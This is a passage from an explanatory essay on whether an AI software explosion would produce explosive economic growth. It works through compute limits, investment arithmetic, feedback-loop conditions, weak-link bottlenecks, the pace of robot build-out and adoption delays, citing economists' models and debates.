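Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. If the developer then doubles its compute, raising T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000, because the developer can also use twice as much of the software. Without more compute, AI researchers could keep inventing algorithms, but the developer would not have the chips to use them.

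The real world may be less restrictive if developers found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Their example is a world in which researchers know exactly which network designs would lead to superintelligence but have too few chips to use them efficiently. Part of the reason we don't live in that world may be that researchers with so few chips couldn't have checked whether such designs worked.

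One figure in their paper supports the idea that developers find the kind of methods they look for. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale that is now tiny. They read Gundlach and colleagues' results as implying gains of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. The faster gains for GPT-2 fit the idea because programmers compete to train a model of that level as fast as possible, so people were looking for small-scale improvements. But methods tuned to one small model may not help much with anything else.

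### How long AI spending can outgrow the economy

If software progress does need ever more chips, someone has to buy them. Basil Halperin, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has written about this in *Running out of GDP*, which their joint paper still listed as forthcoming in September 2026. The worry, according to the joint paper, is that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of when this might start to matter.

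*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to invest $725 billion, 77 per cent more than the year before. This total is a rough measure of AI investment, since it includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI and leaves out every other company. It is about 0.6 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

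If this investment keeps growing by 77 per cent a year and its share of output stays constant, output must also grow by 77 per cent a year. That is more than twice the threshold for explosive growth. If output grows more slowly, the share rises. With output growing at 3 per cent, the share after n years is

0.6 per cent × (1.77 / 1.03)^n

This gives about 5 per cent in 2030, 9 per cent in 2031 and 16 per cent in 2032, so the share passes 10 per cent after a little over five years. In 2033 it is 27 per cent, which is more than many countries save for all kinds of investment. By 2036 AI investment would exceed world output, which is impossible. If the starting figure were twice as large, the share would reach 10 per cent only about 15 months sooner.

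The table shows how many years it takes to reach 10 per cent at other growth rates.

| AI investment grows by | Output grows by 3% a year | Output grows by 10% a year | Output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 5.2 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| 40% a year | 9.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 20% a year | 18 | 32 | never |

Even explosive economic growth would let AI investment keep growing at its 2026 pace for only about four years longer. Slower investment growth makes a much bigger difference to how long it can continue.

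Compute can grow faster than spending because chips keep getting better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so a 77 per cent rise in spending buys about 2.7 times as much. If AI investment stopped gaining share of output and grew only as fast as output, at 3 per cent a year, each year's spending would still buy about 1.5 times as much compute as the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. If AI investment stayed at a constant share of output, the total would eventually double about every 19 months. Growth in compute would slow a lot but not stop, as long as chipmakers kept improving chips at the same rate.

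How much this would slow AI progress depends on how closely progress follows compute. In a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, software progress depends only on compute for experiments. In the long run,

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of experimental compute

so software progress would gradually die out on a fixed stock of chips. The model also implies that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, grows in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute takes 19 months to double instead of seven, the horizon's doubling time also becomes 2.7 times as long.

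Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. It would reach 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the trend continued.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same training methods. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, and they note that their model rules out a software explosion by assumption, so its forecasts can't count as evidence against one. METR's later estimate that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 is another reason for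 caution. If growth in compute did not speed up to match, something other than compute must have made progress faster.

Investors might also slow the growth of spending long before AI takes a tenth of world output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, whose attempts to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief. Investors would probably prefer to fund a thousandfold increase in three tenfold steps, checking the returns after each. If each step took two years, the whole increase would take six, even if the developers were confident from the start.

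But larger investments could turn out to be worthwhile. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links AI investment to effective compute, effective compute to the tasks AI can take over, and the resulting economic growth back to investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE supports much larger investments in AI. That conclusion depends on AI being able to do more paid work as effective compute grows.

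AI can take up a larger share of the economy without leaving less for everything else if it adds to output. The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter built scenarios consistent with a wide range of industry forecasts. By 2030, AI makes up 8 to 39 per cent of the economy in these scenarios, and GDP has grown by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points in total. A rapidly growing AI industry is therefore compatible with anything from a modest boost to growth to a very large one. The figures for AI measure its share of the economy rather than investment in it, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

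### When output pays for research

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better AI raises output, higher output pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combines this loop with links between several kinds of research. Better software gets more AI labour out of each chip, better chip designs make that labour cheaper, and research on both AI software and chips can use the extra labour.

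With only one loop, progress accelerates if 1 per cent more software raises the pace of software gains by more than 1 per cent. With several loops, whether progress accelerates depends on their combined effects. In a simplified case, only software and compute grow.

| | Effect of 1% more software | Effect of 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Yearly addition to compute | +0.1% | +0.1% |

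If compute is fixed, software growth slows, because a 1 per cent rise in software raises its yearly gain by only 0.8 per cent. Suppose instead that software rises by 8 per cent and compute by 1 per cent. The yearly gain in software then rises by 0.8 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 7.2 per cent, and the yearly addition to compute by 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 per cent. Both percentages are only 0.9 times the rises in software and compute themselves, so growth still slows.

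If better AI brings in more money, the result can change. With both 0.1s in the table raised to 0.3, an 8 per cent rise in software and a 3 per cent rise in compute increase their yearly gains by 8.8 and 3.3 per cent respectively, or 1.1 times as much. Software and compute then both grow faster and faster, although the software loop alone would have fizzled out.

Mathematicians call a grid of numbers like this a matrix, M. The overall multipliers, 0.9 and 1.1, are its dominant eigenvalue, written ρ(M). Davidson and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

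ρ(M) > 1

It works for any number of research sectors and types of capital, as long as the matrix includes all their effects on one another.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum of separate loops. If we leave out data and measure capability by effective compute, it becomes

r + y + s × y > 1

Here y is the percentage by which spending on compute rises when capability rises by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which software eventually improves when research compute rises by 1 per cent. In the condition, the r term represents the software loop by itself, the y term represents money spent on training compute, and the s × y term represents money spent on research compute. In the example above, r is 0.6 and s is 1, so y has to be greater than 0.2. If better AI brings in no extra money, y is zero and the condition is again r > 1. If y were above 1, progress would accelerate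 even without new algorithms, because each gain in capability would pay for a more than proportional increase in chips.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply the model using estimates of past returns to research. They find that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. Automating 8 per cent would only double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere.

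In the simulation mentioned earlier, which reaches a singularity within six years, AI does 5 per cent of the tasks outside software research, so its direct effect on output is weak at first. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, AI labour has an exponent of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and a thousandfold increase in it would raise output by about 23 per cent, before counting any effect on research. But in a model with constant exponents, even an effect this small eventually leads to a singularity in output if software reaches one. If r is above 1, software can reach a singularity without extra money, and extra money mainly affects how soon that happens.

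Several assumptions make the result more dramatic. The simulation is a rough calculation that leaves out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do, though Davidson and colleagues think these are important in reality. The 13 per cent figure also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so more AI labour always raises output, however scarce human work becomes. Physical limits on building more compute could also delay the process. If the economy is only just past the threshold for explosive growth, output may take many decades to reach infinity even in the model.

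### A single company's revenue

The money for more chips could come from an AI company's growing revenue instead of a growing economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can also stand for one AI company's revenue. If better AI brings in more customers, the company can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. They consider it obvious that this is already happening.

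Suppose an AI company has $20 billion in yearly revenue, spends a constant share of it on chips, and triples its revenue every year, which is about the recent pace at leading developers. After three years it has $540 billion in revenue and spends 27 times as much on chips. If each dollar also buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, the company buys about 91 times as much compute as it did at the start. Yet its revenue is still less than half a per cent of world output. Some of that revenue may not be new output. If a publisher switches $1 million of spending from a translation agency to the AI company for the same translations, the AI company can buy more chips but GDP stays the same.

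The company's y could therefore be much higher than the whole economy's. If effective compute grows tenfold a year while revenue triples, revenue rises by about 0.48 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. In the example above, any y over 0.2 made the loop accelerate. But some of the revenue growth may have other causes, such as customers gradually finding uses for AI they already have.

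AI companies also get most of their money from investors, so their budgets depend less on current revenue than on what investors expect. A company could double its compute because of a promising demonstration, before it had sold anything, or lose its funding after a disappointing product. The calculation also assumes that one company's purchases don't noticeably raise the price of chips. If every developer tried to expand at once, prices would rise and the same revenue would buy fewer chips.

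A company can't triple its revenue every year for long without affecting the wider economy. After three more years at that rate, its revenue would be about $14.6 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output. To triple again, it would have to take an enormous amount of business from other industries, unless the economy had started to grow much faster.

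## How capabilities can soar while economic growth stays bounded

If software improves faster and faster while the economy's growth rate stays under a ceiling, pass-through must be falling towards zero, meaning that each further 1 per cent improvement in software adds less to output than the last. This could happen because the economy runs short of things that AI can't supply, or because the goods AI makes become so cheap that they hardly count towards output. AI could also keep getting better at research without getting much better at other paid work.

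### Running short of everything else

A restaurant with unlimited free recipes can still serve only as many meals as its one kitchen can cook. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the American economy around this idea. Even if every task but one produced an infinite amount, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

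How tightly a weak link binds depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and on how much of the economy's income AI earns at the start. Suppose σ between AI work and everything else is 0.5, AI starts with a share s of income, and the amount of AI work then rises by a factor of X while nothing else changes. The standard formula reduces to

output, relative to the start = 1 / (s/X + 1 − s)

If AI starts with 60 per cent of income, a thousandfold increase gives 1 / (0.0006 + 0.4), or just under 2.5 times as much output. Starting with 5 per cent, it gives 1 / (0.00005 + 0.95), a single gain of about 5 per cent. Another thousandfold increase would add almost nothing in either case. For other values of σ below 1, the formula is

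output, relative to the start = (s × X^(−m) + 1 − s)^(−1/m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ

| σ | Starts with 60%: X = 1,000 | Starts with 60%: X unlimited | Starts with 5%: X = 1,000 | Starts with 5%: X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 39 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 63 | no limit | 1.41 | no limit |

The bottom row contains the 63-fold rise from the argument for absurd growth, which assumed a σ of 1.

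In a competitive economy, pass-through equals AI's share of income if AI work grows in proportion to software. With σ at 0.5 and a starting share of 0.6, pass-through falls to 0.13 after AI work grows tenfold, 0.015 after a hundredfold increase and 0.0015 after a thousandfold increase. It continues to approach zero as AI work grows, without reaching it.

The evidence on σ is mixed and comes from older machines. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate that σ between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that this σ is close to 1 and can't be reliably distinguished from 1 using the data. He found that σ between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs was above 1, although it may have dropped below 1 for equipment since 2000.

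These figures don't show what happens when AI learns a new task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task, and only the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. For example, a translation program can't make up for a shortage of plumbers, but a robot plumber could. Each newly automated task removes a weak link, so the economy as a whole is more flexible than the σ between tasks suggests.

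The scarce inputs also differ between the two starting shares. If AI already does all the work that people are paid for, it earns about 60 per cent of income, and the scarce inputs are machines, buildings and land. An economy can build more machines, so the 2.5-fold limit lasts only until it does. If AI starts with 5 per cent of income, the scarce input is mostly human labour, which an economy can't manufacture.

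### When growth itself stays bounded

A limit on the level of output doesn't settle how fast output can grow on the way there. The condition below is a fresh derivation, not a published result, but it only combines formulas already given. With a fixed stock of chips, let AI work X rise in step with software, and let software follow the equation for the research loop:

dX/dt = k × X^(1+q)

The growth rate of X is then k × X^q, so q measures how strongly software progress speeds itself up. Once AI's share of income is small, pass-through is roughly s/(1 − s) × X^(−m). Multiplying the two gives the growth that AI adds to output:

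growth of output ≈ k × s/(1 − s) × X^(q − m)

Output growth therefore keeps rising if q is greater than m, where m = (1 − σ)/σ, and falls if q is smaller. If they are equal, growth settles at a constant rate. The exact condition for rising growth is that q exceeds m × (1 − AI's share of income), which is easier to meet while AI's share is large. So if q is smaller than m, growth can rise for a while and then fall.

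The table assumes that σ is 0.5 (so m is 1), that AI starts with 5 per cent of income, and that software initially grows at 100 per cent a year. The growth rates are yearly rates at a given moment.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth at the start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| When software is 100 times as good | 0.5% | 5.3% | 53% |
| When it is 10,000 times as good | 0.05% | 5.3% | 526% |
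| Months until software reaches infinity | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Total rise in output | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In all three columns, software reaches infinity and output gains 5.3 per cent. In the last column, the growth rate of output goes to infinity too. But when that rate passes 53 per cent, only about six hours remain, and output rises by another 0.05 per cent in that time. Nobody would notice such a spike in yearly statistics. A spike matters only if AI starts with a large share of income. With σ at 0.5, that share must be at least 23 per cent for AI to add 30 per cent to output in a single year.

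In the earlier research equation, q equals λ − β, where λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth that AI adds to output must eventually fall if σ is below 1/(1 + q). If λ is at most 1 and ideas do get harder to find, q is less than 1, so a σ of 0.5 or lower is enough, however strong the software loop is. In the earlier example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so q is 0.1 and any σ below 0.91 is enough.

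Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, under which the economy accelerates if the sum of two terms is greater than 1. The first is the elasticity of software gains with respect to software, which here is 1 + q. The second is a "superelasticity", the percentage change in pass-through when software improves by 1 per cent. In the derivation above, the superelasticity approaches −m, so the condition becomes 1 + q − m > 1, which is again q > m. For one case, a process with two steps whose costs add up, they find a superelasticity approaching −1, which is also the value for σ = 0.5.

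Their version doesn't depend on any particular production function. The superelasticity can be positive while AI is still taking over work from people, as in the earlier example of a thousandfold gain, and output can then accelerate even if software grows at a steady rate. The weak-link argument applies after AI has run out of new work to take over.

### Sectors that shrink as they get cheaper

The growth rate of an economy is an average of the growth rates of its sectors, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 per cent of all spending. AI cuts its price by 90 per cent, and customers buy four times as much of it. Spending on bookkeeping falls to 40 per cent of what it was, so its weight in the average falls to about 2 per cent. Real output rises by 4.7 per cent. If the same thing happens a second time, output rises by another 1.9 per cent, and a third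 time by 0.8 per cent.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol studied industries whose productivity hardly rises. These industries take up a growing share of people's spending because their prices rise relative to everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the best-known example of the opposite, a sector that shrank as a share of the economy because it improved. It once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1 per cent of the country's GDP (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

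If AI-made goods took up a shrinking share of spending as they got cheaper, as farm goods did, the economy's growth would depend more and more on sectors that AI had barely touched. But spending on a sector shrinks only if customers don't buy much more when prices fall. If customers bought 20 times as much bookkeeping after a 90 per cent price cut, they would spend twice as much on it as before, and its weight in the economy would grow.

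To see which pattern has been more common, Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. The categories that got cheaper fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Prices also fell steadily in six information-technology categories, but their share of spending rose in every period he examined. When he analysed the six separately, he found no consistent sign that lower prices had caused the rise.

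He also looked for signs that computers were about to push growth above 20 per cent a year, his threshold for an economic singularity. In his model, this can happen if σ between information capital and other inputs exceeds 1. In one simulation, σ is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely high after about 70 years.

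| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in American data |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but at least a century from the threshold, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold |
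| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, so his tests provide little evidence about AI that could do most people's jobs. He regards such machines as different from steam or electricity because they would replace human intelligence, while earlier inventions only helped it. His extrapolations also assume that information technology improves at a constant rate (a q of zero), so they can't show what would happen if software progress kept accelerating.

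### Weak links in the past and future of automation

Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in 70 years of American growth. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving at their actual rate, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

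If the future resembles the past in this respect, a software explosion would affect output mainly by letting AI do new kinds of work. A thousandfold gain at tasks that computers already do would matter much less. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. They used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

They then let automation continue and extend to research. If AI follows the historical pattern of American business, yearly growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes reach infinity around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. A related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), concludes that growth can't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. So the two scenarios differ mostly in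 how fast AI takes over new tasks, which the theory of weak links doesn't determine.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to this assumption. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. It also quotes slower figures from Jones and Tonetti, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

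### Better at algorithms but not at most paid work

AI might also never get good at the rest of the economy's work. Cunningham and colleagues split AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration of software depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at making training runs cheaper while remaining a poor manager, nurse or salesperson, and this would not weaken the software loop.

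AI capabilities could soar while economic growth stays bounded because some work is much easier to check than other work. A computer can measure within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, and an AI system can learn from millions of such measurements. A hospital that reorganises a ward may wait years to find out whether the change worked, and the result is only one example to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that more computing power alone would take AI past human ability at optimising algorithms, but that a lack of data would limit it at other tasks. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

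They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to other work that a computer can check, including mathematics and much of programming, they argue. AI might solve old problems in mathematics, and computational chemistry might lead to new materials, while messier fields hardly changed. Some of this would raise output, so pass-through would be low but not zero.

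They admit dividing abilities so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow system trying to raise its test scores might discover a method that lets AI learn from a few examples on the job, which would quickly make it useful for other work. Or the narrow loop might stall, because systems good only at optimisation may miss improvements that optimisation can't find. A software explosion with little effect on the economy requires AI good enough to keep the research loop going but not good enough to learn most jobs. Erdil, who thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, would say there is little or no difference between those two levels of ability.

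### An intelligence explosion without explosive growth

The economist Samuel Hammond expects an intelligence explosion but doubts that the economy will grow explosively. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he forecasts faster scientific progress and possibly a "quite dramatic" rise in growth. But he struggles to imagine GDP growth "ever reaching 30% on a sustained basis", even with cheap nuclear fusion.

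Hammond criticises the growth models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu for letting an economy expand indefinitely by adding more AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, new ideas from extra research can fully offset the diminishing returns to adding machines and AI workers. This result depends on their figure of 0.32 for the return to research. Hammond expects that figure to fall towards zero as researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. He compares the AI workers to guest workers in Qatar, whose labour adds little because the supply is almost unlimited.

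His next objection is that one company or sector can have increasing returns while the economy as a whole doesn't. For example, a pizzeria that reinvests its profits may keep getting better at making pizza, but when people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, what the pizzeria learned doesn't necessarily help anyone make them.

Hammond also argues that growth is limited by how much people can consume. A day has only 24 hours, and the television host Jay Leno can't drive all his cars at once. If the owners of AI spent their income only on building more machines, Hammond thinks production would exceed consumption and the investments would fail, like China's empty housing developments. As people grew richer, they would spend more on things like status and human company. He also points out that GDP depends on what people will pay, so a planet made of diamond would add nothing to GDP if nobody valued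 it. If we could reach it, diamonds would soon be as cheap as sand.

Hammond favours a view of technology in which each year adds a roughly constant amount instead of a constant percentage. If income is 100 and grows by 2 a year, growth starts at 2 per cent. If AI raises the yearly gain to 20, growth jumps to 20 per cent, then falls to 10 per cent after five years, when income is 200, and to 4 per cent after twenty years, when income is 500. He forecasts a temporary speed-up made up of many separate S-shaped curves, which would end sooner if it were more dramatic.

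The point about consumers is weaker than it looks, because GDP includes investment, and an economy could spend many years building power stations, laboratories and weapons before it ran out of things its owners or governments wanted. The decline of the 0.32 figure is a prediction, and he doesn't estimate how fast it would happen. Even if a more dramatic speed-up ends sooner, growth could still be explosive while it lasts. If AI let the economy grow tenfold in six years and then stall, growth would average 47 per cent a year over those six years.

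Very fast technological progress is compatible with economic growth below 30 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They assume that productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, normally rises by about 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy becomes about 3.5 times as productive in a century. Achieving the same gain in ten years would require productivity growth of 13 per cent a year. Their conservative scenario has more than three centuries of progress in ten years, before allowing for slow experiments and equipment shortages. That would raise productivity about 50-fold, or 48 per cent a year.

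### How long the bottlenecks would last

*The Great Inflection* (2023) is a debate about explosive growth between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. Both assume that AI can do most or all of the tasks people do today. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu gives it a 65 per cent chance, while Clancy gives it 10 to 20 per cent.

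Clancy begins with the twentieth century and supposes that an economy must complete a long list of tasks to invent anything. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people and takes half the time. If machines instead take over 1 per cent of the tasks every year, while invention gets harder so that each task needs 1 per cent more hours, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 per cent. Growth can explode only if automation speeds up a lot or reaches every task.

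Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep economic growth bounded. Crops take a season to grow, and researchers have to wait for diseases to progress. Some jobs leave no data for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them at an apprentice's pace. People still pay to see live concerts even though perfect recordings are available. Some work only cancels out other work. If two rival companies both use AI to write better advertisements, for example, neither may sell more. Laws and licences would also take time to change. Clancy thinks no single bottleneck would be enough, but that they would add up, and that the output of sectors without bottlenecks would become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP.

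Besiroglu replies that a few bottlenecks still leave room for enormous growth. He thinks automation could multiply output by ten or a hundred even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The earlier formula for research tasks supports his estimate if we apply it to the whole economy. Output can then rise by a factor of up to 1/h^(1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks left to people. If h is a quarter, the limit is 10 when σ is 0.4, 16 when σ is 0.5 and about 100 when σ is 0.7. These limits are higher than those in the first table because the replaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

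The growth rate then depends on how long AI takes to get from none of the tasks to three quarters of them.

| Years to automate three quarters of tasks | Yearly growth if σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 59% |
| 20 | 15% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 4.7% |

Besiroglu says that automation on this scale would have to take around a century to prevent explosive growth. By this calculation, 20 years would be slow enough if σ is 0.5, since growth of 15 per cent is below his threshold of about 20 per cent. But the calculation leaves out extra investment in machines and buildings, which would raise growth.

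He also expects AI to advance faster than earlier machines did. Most of those machines automated one small step and forced businesses to reorganise around it, whereas a single AI system might learn many jobs at once. If one kind of work is holding everything back, its price rises and investors have more reason to automate it. Clancy answers that this incentive has always existed. Businesses have spent more and more on automating the expensive work that remains, yet growth hasn't sped up.

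Growth can also jump once AI automates the weak links. With σ at 0.5, output can reach at most 100 times its starting level when people do a tenth of the tasks, and 10,000 times when they do a hundredth. An economy could therefore grow modestly for years and then surge as AI learned the last difficult jobs. Besiroglu agrees with Jones and Tonetti that this could happen, but they disagree about when.

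Trammell and Korinek give a reason to think most weak links won't last forever. As an economy gets richer, wages rise, but the cost of a robot doesn't have to. A $10 million robot gardener isn't worth buying when gardeners earn $40,000 a year, but it might be if they earned $2 million. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages should eventually make them worth building, even without further progress in AI.

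A task that people want humans to do will remain a weak link however high wages rise. Korinek suggests that people may go on paying for human childcare, athletes, artists and priests, and for human oversight of AI. Motorcycles are faster than sprinters, for example, but people watch the Olympics to see humans compete. If such services made up a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, they would cap output at 100 times its starting level. The cap would bound growth in the long run, but an economy that approached it within 30 years would grow by almost 17 per cent a year on average until then.

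### How fast factories and robots could multiply

If AI can do physical work as well, the limit on growth is how quickly an economy can build things. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. AI would do the planning and supervision, and robots would do the manual work. Together they could mine materials, build factories and make more robots without waiting for human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build and test the first capable robots.

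One estimate of the possible pace starts from current construction times. A high-tech factory or power station now takes one to three years to build, and Tesla finished its car factory in Shanghai in ten months. If automated factories could double their number every two years at full capacity, but used only three quarters of that capacity to build new factories, their number would grow by 75 per cent every two years, or about 32 per cent a year. That is just above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

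The other estimate is based on a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers earning $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours as one person, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 a year in electricity, maintenance and other costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. If its owners spent all the profit on more robots, the number of robots could double about every six months, which is 300 per cent growth a year.

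That pace would be hard to keep up, because the calculation values the robots' work at today's wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall. If it fell by four fifths, each robot would earn $50,000 a year and clear $25,000 after costs, enough for the number of robots to grow by only 25 per cent a year. Cheaper robots would offset some of this slowdown. The factory estimate is less sensitive to wages, but it assumes that factories can copy both themselves and the mines, power stations and chip plants they rely on. Whichever of these took longest to copy would limit how fast the whole system could grow.

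MacAskill and Moorhouse specify that they mean physical expansion, not GDP, partly because of Baumol's cost disease. If factory goods became nearly free, the number of factories could double every few years while measured output grew much more slowly.

They don't think energy or materials would stop the expansion early. They estimate that solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans, or a similar share of its deserts, would supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. If energy use grew as fast as the factories, at 32 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 17 years.

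## Delays, measurement and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Economic growth could also stay ordinary during a software explosion because businesses take time to change. An explosion that lasted a few months could end before most of them had bought the new AI, let alone reorganised their work around it. Pass-through would then look close to zero at first, even if it later turned out to be high.

### A one-year explosion and seven years of adoption

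Suppose AI software improves enormously in year 1 and then stops improving. A business that adopts the new AI can produce twice as much with the same staff and equipment. Businesses start adopting it in year 2, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the last ones join. Without AI, the economy would grow by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Businesses using the new AI at the end of the year | Growth of output in that year |
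|---|---|---|
| 1 (software explosion) | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 65% | 26% |
| 6 | 85% | 15% |
| 7 | 95% | 9% |
| 8 | 100% | 6% |
| 9 | 100% | 3% |

Slow adoption delays the surge in growth and spreads it out. Growth looks normal in the year of the explosion and peaks four years after software has stopped improving. By the end of year 8, the economy is twice as large as it would have been without AI. It would have been just as large by then if every business had adopted the AI in year 2, but growth in that year would have been 106 per cent.

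Spreading the gain over time may be enough to keep growth below a given ceiling. In this example, growth never reaches the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. A larger gain would need a longer delay to stay below the same ceiling. The next table gives average yearly growth for different gains and adoption times, again on top of 3 per cent growth. The 63-fold gain is the earlier estimate of the effect of a thousandfold improvement in software when AI does nearly all the work.

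| Eventual gain in output | Adopted over 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 10-fold | 63% | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| 63-fold | 136% | 56% | 27% | 14% |

Adoption has taken several decades before. The economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories benefited from electricity. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity surged only in the 1920s, after factory owners had replaced the central steam engine and its belts with a separate motor for each machine.

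Both tables assume that software stops improving. If it kept improving faster and faster, and businesses always used the software of five years ago, output would accelerate as it would have without the delay, but five years later. A constant delay therefore can't keep growth bounded forever. Delays could do that only if each improvement took longer to spread than the one before.

### How AI could shorten the delay

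Companies that adopt new software have to connect it to old records, rewrite procedures and train staff. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work itself. An AI worker that could read the same emails and use the same programs as a human accountant might need as little preparation as a new hire. New firms built around AI could also take customers from slower ones, so the economy wouldn't have to wait for every old firm to change.

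Large companies have been quick to buy AI. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But $100,000 may not cover one senior employee's salary, so a company can spend that much without changing much about how it works.

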